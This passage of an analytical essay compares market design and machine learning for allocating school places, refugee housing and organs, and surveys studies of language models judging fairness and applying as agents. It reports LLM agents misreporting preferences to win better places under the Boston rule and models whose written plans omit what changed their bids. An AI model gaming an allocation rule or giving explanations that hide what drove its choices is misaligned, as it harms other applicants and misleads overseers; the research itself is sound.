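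| US kidney list | Yes | The patient keeps her priority and stays on dialysis |

Being able to refuse an assignment protects people even when nobody agrees on the objective. If an algorithm sends a family to a town where a violent former partner lives, the family can decline without first persuading the designers to add a variable. But how well this protects them depends on what alternative they have if they decline.

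Suppose a family in a shelter accepts the first sponsor it is offered, in Denver. Its agreement can still count even if it has no good alternative, just as a patient who will die without an operation can validly consent to it. It matters more who made the alternative bad, and whether refusing would take away something the person was owed. HIAS did not cause the war, and a family that turned down Denver could wait for another city, so its acceptance is a good reason to go ahead. It would be different if a state that already owed a refugee housing told her to accept a canton or lose her benefits. The state itself would then have made refusing a bad option, and her "yes" would tell us little except that she couldn't easily give up the benefits.

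Even when a family validly accepts a place in Denver, it has agreed only that Denver is better than the shelter. It has not endorsed the rule the agency used to choose Denver over New York. So an agency with a 95% acceptance rate can't claim that 95% of families support its objective, especially when most of them have nowhere else to go.

### San Francisco's schools

San Francisco spent years asking families what its school assignment system should do. In 2011 the district had introduced a version of the top trading cycles algorithm, which let families rank any elementary school in the city. Siblings of current pupils had priority, then children from neighbourhoods with the lowest test scores. The district's first stated aim was to reverse racial isolation. By December 2018 the school board had found that segregation had increased, and it voted to replace the system.

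Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, looked for the reasons in 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017, interviews with 13 parents and online discussions. Among children with the neighbourhood priority, 96% were assigned their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. By the usual measure of preference-based matching, the system served the children with priority extremely well. Yet they enrolled in schools where an average of 45% of third graders met the state standard in English, compared with 57% at the schools where other children enrolled.

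Choice had still helped, because their neighbourhood schools averaged only 32%. But some families had no car or no time for a long school run, and many had no time to research 72 programmes. The district had wanted integration, but the algorithm it installed was designed to satisfy families' rankings. Those rankings were divided by race and income, so satisfying them could not produce mixed classrooms.

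The steps of the algorithm are public, but none of the 13 parents interviewed felt they clearly understood it. Parents called it "the lottery", though it used chance only to break ties. The interviews are weak evidence about the families the district most wanted to help, since every household that gave details had a parent with a degree and none of the parents was Black.

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that ranking schools is a poor way to take part in a decision like this. A parent could tell the district which existing school she preferred, but not that she wanted a better one nearby, which is what the district's African American Parent Advisory Council had asked for. They suggest that families could rate features such as distance, give their views on the order of priorities, or discuss the aims together. Rating features would make exaggeration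 possible again. Asking about the order of priorities seems more promising because it asks people the disputed question directly.

After the 2018 vote, the district held 11 committee meetings, 12 public workshops and four online sessions, according to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* (2023). Stanford researchers simulated the options. In December 2020 the board adopted a plan that would let families choose among schools within a zone. Researchers who had worked with the district since 2019, quoted in Roth's *School choice in San Francisco* (2026), concluded that zones with reserved seats would make high-poverty schools less segregated and keep children near home, but reduce choice. They concluded that citywide choice with reserved seats could reduce segregation further, but families would find it harder to predict where their child would go. No policy was best on every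 aim, so someone still had to decide which aim to compromise.

The zones were never used. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) postponed them because of "district circumstances", and in October 2026 the board voted 5–2 for another plan. It would guarantee every child a seat near home and limit citywide applications to special options such as language programmes. The district had surveyed nearly 3,000 people. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that 72% said an alternative with more choice would meet their needs, while 48% said so of the adopted plan.

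The board had reasons to go against the survey. Its members argued that open choice favours families with time to navigate the system and leaves schools in poorer areas short of pupils and money. Superintendent Maria Su said that families should not have to "roll the dice", according to KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026). A survey about what would suit each respondent also doesn't show what they think is fair to everyone, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. But some parents warned that the plan would hurt lower-income families, and the older data support them. About three-quarters of the children with neighbourhood priority in 2017 had enrolled in schools outside the neighbourhoods that qualified for it.

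Participation has so far changed very little for San Francisco's children. Years of consultation helped produce a policy that no family ever used, and the 2011 system is still running. SFUSD (2026) promises more meetings before a final vote in April 2027 and a start in the 2028–29 school year, but says they will work out the details of a direction the board has already set. It also promises to invest in schools in every neighbourhood, but Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many families doubt this will work.

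### Patients and organ rules

US transplant policy gives patients a more formal role. A 1999 federal rule reserved at least a quarter of the seats on the national transplant network's board for patients, donors and their families. It also required the board to invite comments on proposed policies and take them into account.

The board can still make a change before taking comments on it. When it changed the lung score by emergency procedure in 2026, patients and doctors could object only after the decision. Their comments did not stop the change, though they may influence what replaces it.

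British patients identified a flaw in the liver score, its five-year limit, and warned about it, but they had less success getting it removed. A consultation would have more influence if the authority had to publish its answer to each serious objection before a new rule took effect.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Parts of it already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, several of which involve allocation.

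| Decision | Does Annex III list it? |
|---|---|
| Admitting or assigning people to schools, universities or training | Yes |
| Judging who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare | Yes, when public authorities use the system or have it used for them |
| Examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits | Yes |
| Choosing where an accepted refugee will live | Not by name |
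| Ranking patients for a donated organ | Not by name, though it may fall under healthcare or the rules on medical devices |

The Dutch version of GeoMatch places people who already have the right to stay, so the entry on asylum applications does not clearly cover it, though a regulator might include it under public services. The school entry probably does not cover deferred acceptance or top trading cycles, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If so, a city could assign every pupil by computer without any of the high-risk duties, even though its priority rules would matter as much to a family as any forecast.

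None of those duties applies yet to the uses in Annex III. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment passed in 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the requirements on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the EU only gave itself more time. People subject to these systems could also object to the delay, because it makes them wait longer for the Act's protections.

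When the duties apply, developers of listed systems will have to document what the system is designed to optimise. Authorities will have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, and explain its role if they ask. The staff who oversee it must be able to override it and must be aware of the tendency to rely too readily on a computer. These duties would make an objective easier to find and criticise, but they leave the choice of objective to the authority and its supplier.

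The Act is stricter about experiments. Developers who test a listed system in real conditions before it enters service generally need informed consent from the people they test it on. Switzerland is outside the EU, but an EU country repeating the Swiss trial might need refugees' consent first, if placement is a listed use.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. There are exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. A placement that an officer approves would normally fall outside the article. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if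 the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If officers follow 97% of recommendations, a refugee's lawyer could readily argue that the same applies to placements, and the agency would have to show that the officers really considered each case.

### Germany's bill

Germany's government agreed in July 2026 on a bill to expand the use of AI in migration administration, and parliament was still debating it in late November. Köver and Biselli describe three main powers it would give authorities in *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (2026). Authorities could use personal data to develop, train and run AI systems. With certain safeguards, this could include data on religion, political beliefs and sexual orientation. They could also search case records for patterns, such as frequent rejections of applicants with particular characteristics. If they doubted what an applicant had told them, they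 could automatically compare it with public information from the internet.

The government says this would make procedures faster, more consistent and safer. The bill is about who may come or stay, which is a more serious decision than where someone lives, but it raises a question about consent that also applies to GeoMatch. The people whose records train a model gave their details to obtain protection, and most will gain nothing from the new use, because the model will later affect other people's cases.

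Nicolaus (2026) reports in *KI in Asylverfahren* that more than 30 organisations appealed against the bill and that experts criticised it at a parliamentary hearing on 23 November. Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights called the blanket use of data disproportionate. Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights objected that the bill bans discriminatory algorithms without specifying how to measure discrimination or who should check for it. The organisations pointed to the Netherlands, where the tax authority had used nationality in an automated risk score and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits.

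They want authorities to anonymise personal data and use it only with the person's consent. But an applicant may not feel free to refuse a request from the office deciding her case. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be freely given when a public authority has this kind of power over someone. Asking after the final decision would help, though people may still fear that refusing would hurt a later renewal or a relative's application.

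The organisations also want authorities to tell applicants, before deciding, whether and how they used AI. This demand is easier to defend because it helps even an applicant who was never free to refuse. If the software has confused her with another person or misread her diploma, she can correct the mistake before the decision is made instead of having to challenge it in court.

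## How far market design carries over to AI systems

Market designers and machine learning researchers both build systems that decide who gets what. Machine learning researchers usually treat a person's file as data, while market designers treat it as a report by someone who wants a particular result and may write something else once they know the rule. Market designers also state the properties an assignment must have, such as stability, before they optimise anything, and they try to prove which properties no rule can satisfy together.

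Such a proof can save much wasted effort. Business schools, for instance, have to give each student a whole timetable when popular courses have too few seats. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that any strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule for such problems must be a dictatorship. In practice, students would have to choose in turn, and the first would take all five of her courses before the second took any. Designers therefore settled for slightly weaker versions of both properties. Course Match, which Wharton and Columbia Business School have adopted, gives students nearly equal budgets of pretend money and searches for prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats.

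### Fairness as a constraint or as the aim

The two fields also mean different things by fairness, according to *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2020). In machine learning, fairness is typically a constraint. A developer might maximise accuracy while keeping two groups' error rates close, which yields an acceptable model rather than the fairest one. Market designers usually put people's welfare into the objective itself.

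Machine learning definitions of fairness also tend to assume that a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone. Ignoring what people want can harm them, and Finocchiaro and colleagues cite work showing that a rule requiring parity between groups can leave every group worse off. Suppose town X has Arabic interpreters and town Y has Tigrinya interpreters, and refugees have a 60% chance of finding work where an interpreter speaks their language and 40% elsewhere. Sending each language group to the town with its interpreters gives everyone a 60% chance. If each town must take half of each group, the average chance falls to 50% for both groups.

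Market designers, by contrast, often wrongly assume that they know people's preferences or can simply ask, and they tend to miss patterns of discrimination. In online advertising, both fields can miss the same problem. Suppose an employer bids 10 cents to show a job advert to any qualified person, and a clothing firm bids 12 cents to reach women. Men see the job advert and women see the clothing advert, even though the employer bid the same amount for men and women. Testing only the predictions would not reveal the problem, because they are accurate, and neither would checking only the auction, because the highest bidder won.

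Machine learning, like market design, has impossibility proofs, which show that several common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. Machine learning researchers also often ask whom a model's errors harm. A refugee agency that learned from both fields would recognize that someone might have a reason to claim to speak French, whether or not it was true, and would also check whether its least accurate forecasts were mainly for people of one nationality.

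### What the proofs take as given

In *The normative gap*, Hitzig (2019) uses Boston's school reform to argue that market design can put an ideal theory of justice into practice. An ideal theory sets out principles for a society in which people broadly act justly, as opposed to one with a history of segregation. This creates a gap between what policymakers wanted and what the algorithm is designed to achieve. Hitzig warns that market design may make it harder for people to criticise a policy on moral grounds and may serve as "a technology of depoliticization". A parent who complains that the good schools are all across town might be told that the algorithm is strategy-proof. San Francisco's attempt to integrate its schools by satisfying families' rankings fits this description well.

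Designers also usually take capacities and priorities as given. Acharya and colleagues treat the number of slots in each town and the floor as inputs to their proofs. Their mechanism would still be strategy-proof if every prosperous town refused to take part, because refugees could still rank the remaining towns honestly without being worse off for it. Similarly, deferred acceptance can rule out justified envy in a city where families buy priority by moving near a good school.

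Economists usually judge a design by how well it satisfies people's preferences. In *Ethics and Market Design*, Li (2017), a market designer, doubts that this is enough. In a survey of philosophers, only 24% accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes this standard. Li also thinks that economists have no special ability to settle moral disputes, but that they shouldn't wait for someone else to settle them.

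Li's solution is to divide the work. Market designers study f(d), the consequences of design d, and ethics supplies v, the value of those consequences. The value may also depend on the procedure, so Li writes it as v(d, f(d)). For example, Li argues that letting students choose their courses would be valuable even if the university could predict which ones they wanted. Designers should therefore report separately on whether a design is fair, is transparent, raises welfare and protects people's agency, and let policymakers weigh the answers, an approach Li calls "informed neutrality".

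This is a good answer to the charge that designers impose their own theory of justice, provided they show officials several designs. It is a weaker answer to the point about capacities and priorities, because comparing five algorithms for the same schools does not show what adding one more good school would do. Designers could often find out by rerunning the algorithm with different inputs. The version of Annie that plans for future arrivals already estimates how much employment would be lost if a town had one fewer slot, and an agency could take that figure to the town's council.

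### The same problems in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, call a badly chosen objective "reward misspecification". A related idea, Goodhart's law, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. In allocation, this can happen because people respond to the rule, as German hospitals did when they reported dialysis that had never taken place. It can also happen when everyone is honest, because an optimiser tends to pick options whose value its model has overestimated.

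*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* describes methods that make an optimiser more cautious. One maximises a low estimate of the benefit instead of the average estimate. Suppose a refugee's forecast chance of employment is 60% in town X, give or take 15 points, and 55% in town Y, give or take 3. An ordinary optimiser chooses X. A cautious one compares 45% with 52% and chooses Y. Another method penalises the system for moving far from past practice, and developers of language models often do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings. These methods protect against bad estimates, but they can't help if employment was the wrong target.

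Training on people's ratings raises a further problem, because people disagree. Developers commonly show people two answers, ask which is better and fit a score r to the results. Soumalias and colleagues point out that learning a student's preferences from pairs of timetables is much the same task. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

chance that a person prefers a to b = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(a) − r(b)])).

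Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to a parent and 40% to the patient who has waited longest. The formula scores the parent higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that always picks the higher score will choose the parent every time, even though 40% of people would choose the other patient.

Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should learn from social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn conflicting views into one decision. The counting method can change the result. Suppose three members of a five-person panel rank urgency first, waiting time second and a lottery third, while the other two rank waiting time first, the lottery second and urgency third. Urgency wins if only first places count, but waiting time wins by seven points to six under the Borda count, which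 here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. An authority that asked the public how to rank patients would have to choose a counting method and should publish it before collecting answers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) raises a more basic objection, arguing that AI systems should not target preferences at all. They should instead meet standards that suit their social role and that the people concerned have negotiated. Market designers already accept part of this, since, as Li observes, they tend not to treat racist preferences as equally worthy of satisfaction. A placement system built on negotiated standards of this kind would ignore a town's wish to receive no Muslims, however strongly its residents felt.

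### Asking a language model what is fair

A general-purpose language model can divide goods or rank patients without anyone writing down an objective. Training gives it some tendencies, which researchers have begun to compare with people's judgments. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models' divisions did not match people's preferences and that models failed to use money to even out an unequal division. Some models performed very differently when they chose from a menu of divisions instead of composing their own.

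Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about their own share of some goods. In one question, the participant is one of four pirates dividing ten items, which the participant values at $236, and gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total ($59). If another pirate gets a diamond, a stone bust and a radio, which the participant values at $101, the division is not envy-free, because the participant would rather have that bundle. But it meets a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, because without the diamond that bundle is worth only $63, less than the participant's $73.

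The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. Newer and larger models were no closer to people. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed in 61% of cases, and the much smaller Phi-4 in 67%. People accepted a share that met only one of the weaker standards about half the time, whereas the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did. When a swap would have benefited both sides, people took it less than half the time, but every model took it more than 80% of the time. Some people also made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

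The standard the models applied depended on the question. For three models, Han and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning and identify the main criterion. The table leaves out envy-free divisions, for which the models usually cited envy-freeness however the question was worded.

| What the model saw | What it had to decide | Most common criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Its own share only | Is the share acceptable? | A proportional share (75–100% of answers) |
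| Everyone's shares and how the others valued them | Is the share acceptable? | Envy-freeness (56–95%) |
| Everyone's shares | Keep the share or swap it? | Its own gain (65–97%) |

People's answers also changed with the question. They found 73% of shares acceptable when asked directly, but kept only 31% when offered a swap. An official who consults a model may therefore choose a standard of fairness without realizing it, just by how they word the question. The study is narrow, though, because its participants came mainly from the United States and Canada, and nobody in its scenarios had a greater need or a longer wait than anyone else.

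*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about need. It tested how models that are now one or two generations old choose between two patients. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. The less popular choice made up 17% of people's answers but only 0.2% to 6% of the models'. The models rarely chose to toss a coin when given that option.

This contrast partly reflects the study's design, which compares many people with one model asked many times. A published rule would also give the same answer each time, and patients would want it to. The more serious finding is that the models followed different rules. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people chose the opposite. A hospital that relied on such a model could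 therefore end up with a different objective if it switched suppliers.

Training on people's decisions improved the models' predictions. After learning from 3,960 choices, Qwen-3-14B correctly predicted 77% of new ones, up from 58%. But a decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, and a doctor can see how a decision tree reaches its result. The trained models also misplaced their coin tosses, with more than 60% coming in cases where the person had made a choice.

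*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, the survey-based project described earlier, gives three reasons why a moral decision might fall to a computer. The decision may be too urgent to wait for a person, too minor to be worth a person's time, or dependent on a calculation that people can't do. Kidney exchange needs a computer for the third reason. None of the three applies to a choice between two patients for one kidney, so anyone who wants to give that choice to a language model needs another argument.

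### Models that take down preferences

Language models may be more useful for finding out what people want. In Course Match, students use a form to enter a value for each course and say which courses go well or badly together. Many use it poorly, and some make outright mistakes. An improved version also has them choose between two timetables at a time, which is easier but becomes tiring after twenty questions.

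Soumalias and colleagues let a language model answer those questions for the student. The student writes one statement, for example that she wants Fridays free, prefers morning laboratories and needs either course D or E, but not both. The model uses the statement to compare pairs of timetables, and a second model learns the student's values from the comparisons. In simulations, students got timetables worth 19.3% more to them than those based on the form alone. When students answered twenty questions themselves, the gain was 14.2%.

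These figures are promising but come from an easy test. Another language model wrote the students' statements from a list of their invented preferences, and real students may forget what matters to them or describe it badly. Every course also had unlimited room, so the test measured how well the system learned what each student wanted, but not how it handled competition for seats. The researchers prove that their training method can cope with a language model's mistakes, as long as the model answers more than half the questions correctly. In their tests it got at least 71% right.

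The larger advantage of free text is that people can state wishes the form has no box for. Some parents in San Francisco wanted better local schools, which an assignment algorithm couldn't have given them, but a district that read thousands of such requests would at least know what its form had left out.

### Agents that apply on someone's behalf

Applicants can use language models too. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) set up markets with five applicants and five places, such as jobs or nurseries. Agents built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash either submitted rankings to an algorithm or negotiated in words for up to 30 rounds. Each combination of market, preferences and model ran 100 times.

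A central procedure was still needed even though the agents could talk to each other. Under deferred acceptance, at least 86% of the results were stable in every combination. When the software decided who talked to whom, no more than 60% of the negotiated results were stable in any combination. When applicants' agents chose whom to approach, nearly all the results were stable in a few combinations, but fewer than 70% were stable in most.

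The agents also understood the rules better than people do. In the two settings that allow a comparison, they ranked truthfully 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment. Some agents named the procedure and its best strategy without being told either, presumably because both appear in their training data. Under the Boston rule, many agents misreported their preferences, and those that did often got a better place.

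Rules that work well with people may work less well with AI agents acting for them. One variant of deferred acceptance sets aside priority claims that block other people's swaps without helping the person who holds them. It isn't strategy-proof, but people were more honest under it than under ordinary deferred acceptance (about 70% against 55%). Agents were less honest under the variant than under the ordinary version (87% against 95%), although their false rankings often did them no good. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes gaming easier than it would be in a real city.

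A city that still used the Boston rule could expect more gaming once families had such agents. If all the agents were equally good, parents' groups would lose much of their advantage over less informed families, but everyone's place would depend on guesses about other agents' lists. If only some families could afford a good agent, the gap might widen. Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent can't gain by misreporting a family's preferences, so its main task is to work out what they are, though the rule can't protect a family whose agent gets them wrong.

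Weaker models make mistakes even when they can safely report their preferences honestly. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models chosen because they made such mistakes. Acting as students under deferred acceptance, the models ranked 1% to 8% of school pairs in the wrong order. A short note explaining that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Telling the models to plan through the rounds or think about the other students made their choices worse overall.

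The same researchers found that changes in the models' written plans did not show which prompts had improved their bidding. In an auction where the best strategy is to bid what an item is worth to you, a note explaining why this is safe reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans written after reading the note repeated its reasoning. Another prompt made the models discuss the worst case much more, with no clear effect on their bids. The plans still predicted the bids closely, and when a plan named a dollar amount, the bid matched it almost exactly.

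### An allocator that can be argued with

Suppose an agency gives a language model the families' letters and a list of towns, tells it to place everyone fairly, and lets families reply to its proposals. The agency would lose some guarantees that it has with a published algorithm. To say that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof is to make a claim about a fixed rule f. For every family, every false ranking r′ and every set of rankings R from the other families,

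f(true ranking, R) is at least as good for the family as f(r′, R).

Economists can prove this because they know f and know that a report can only be a ranking. Neither condition holds when a model reads letters, because a letter can say anything and nobody can write down the rule the model follows in responding to it.

Testing can't replace the proof. If testers try 1,000 persuasive letters and none changes the result, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar letters would work. But families or their agents will look for wording that works rather than write letters at random, and they will share what they find, as Boston parents shared their tactics.

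A published rule also makes decisions easier to challenge. A family that misses out on town X can learn that another family had higher priority, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. A language model can always produce a fluent explanation, but a family couldn't be sure that it covered everything that affected the decision. Zhu and colleagues found that a note could improve models' bids without appearing in the explanations they produced. When the US lung score disadvantaged patients with type O blood, officials could trace the fault to one curve and correct it. They couldn't correct an unwritten objective this way, and the developer's next update may change the objective without anyone deciding to.

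Those who favour flexible judgment can reply that formal guarantees cover only the information recorded on the form. British liver patients value hospitals' discretion for that reason. Human officials offer no proofs either, and testers can have a model decide the same case a thousand times with only the nationality changed, which they cannot ask of a placement officer. If the procedure matters as well as the result, as Li thinks, a family gains something by being able to give its reasons and get an answer.

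The point about forms is the strongest of these, but it supports using a model to listen to people more than it supports letting the model decide. An agency could separate the two tasks:

1. A mother writes that cold air makes her son's asthma worse.
2. The model turns this into a proposed entry in her file, such as "medical need for a mild climate".
3. She corrects the entry if it is wrong, and a doctor confirms it.
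4. A published algorithm uses the confirmed entry in the same way for every family.

The model shouldn't carry out the last step, the matching, by itself. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on college admissions problems, reports that their performance depended on the number of students. A short program can run deferred acceptance exactly for any number of students.

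Under this arrangement, a family could again safely rank towns honestly if the algorithm was strategy-proof. The family could still exaggerate a medical need, as on any form, and somebody would still have to decide how much a mild climate should count. If a letter raised something that fit no entry, an official could grant an exception and record the reason. If the same exception kept coming up, the agency could add it to the published rule.
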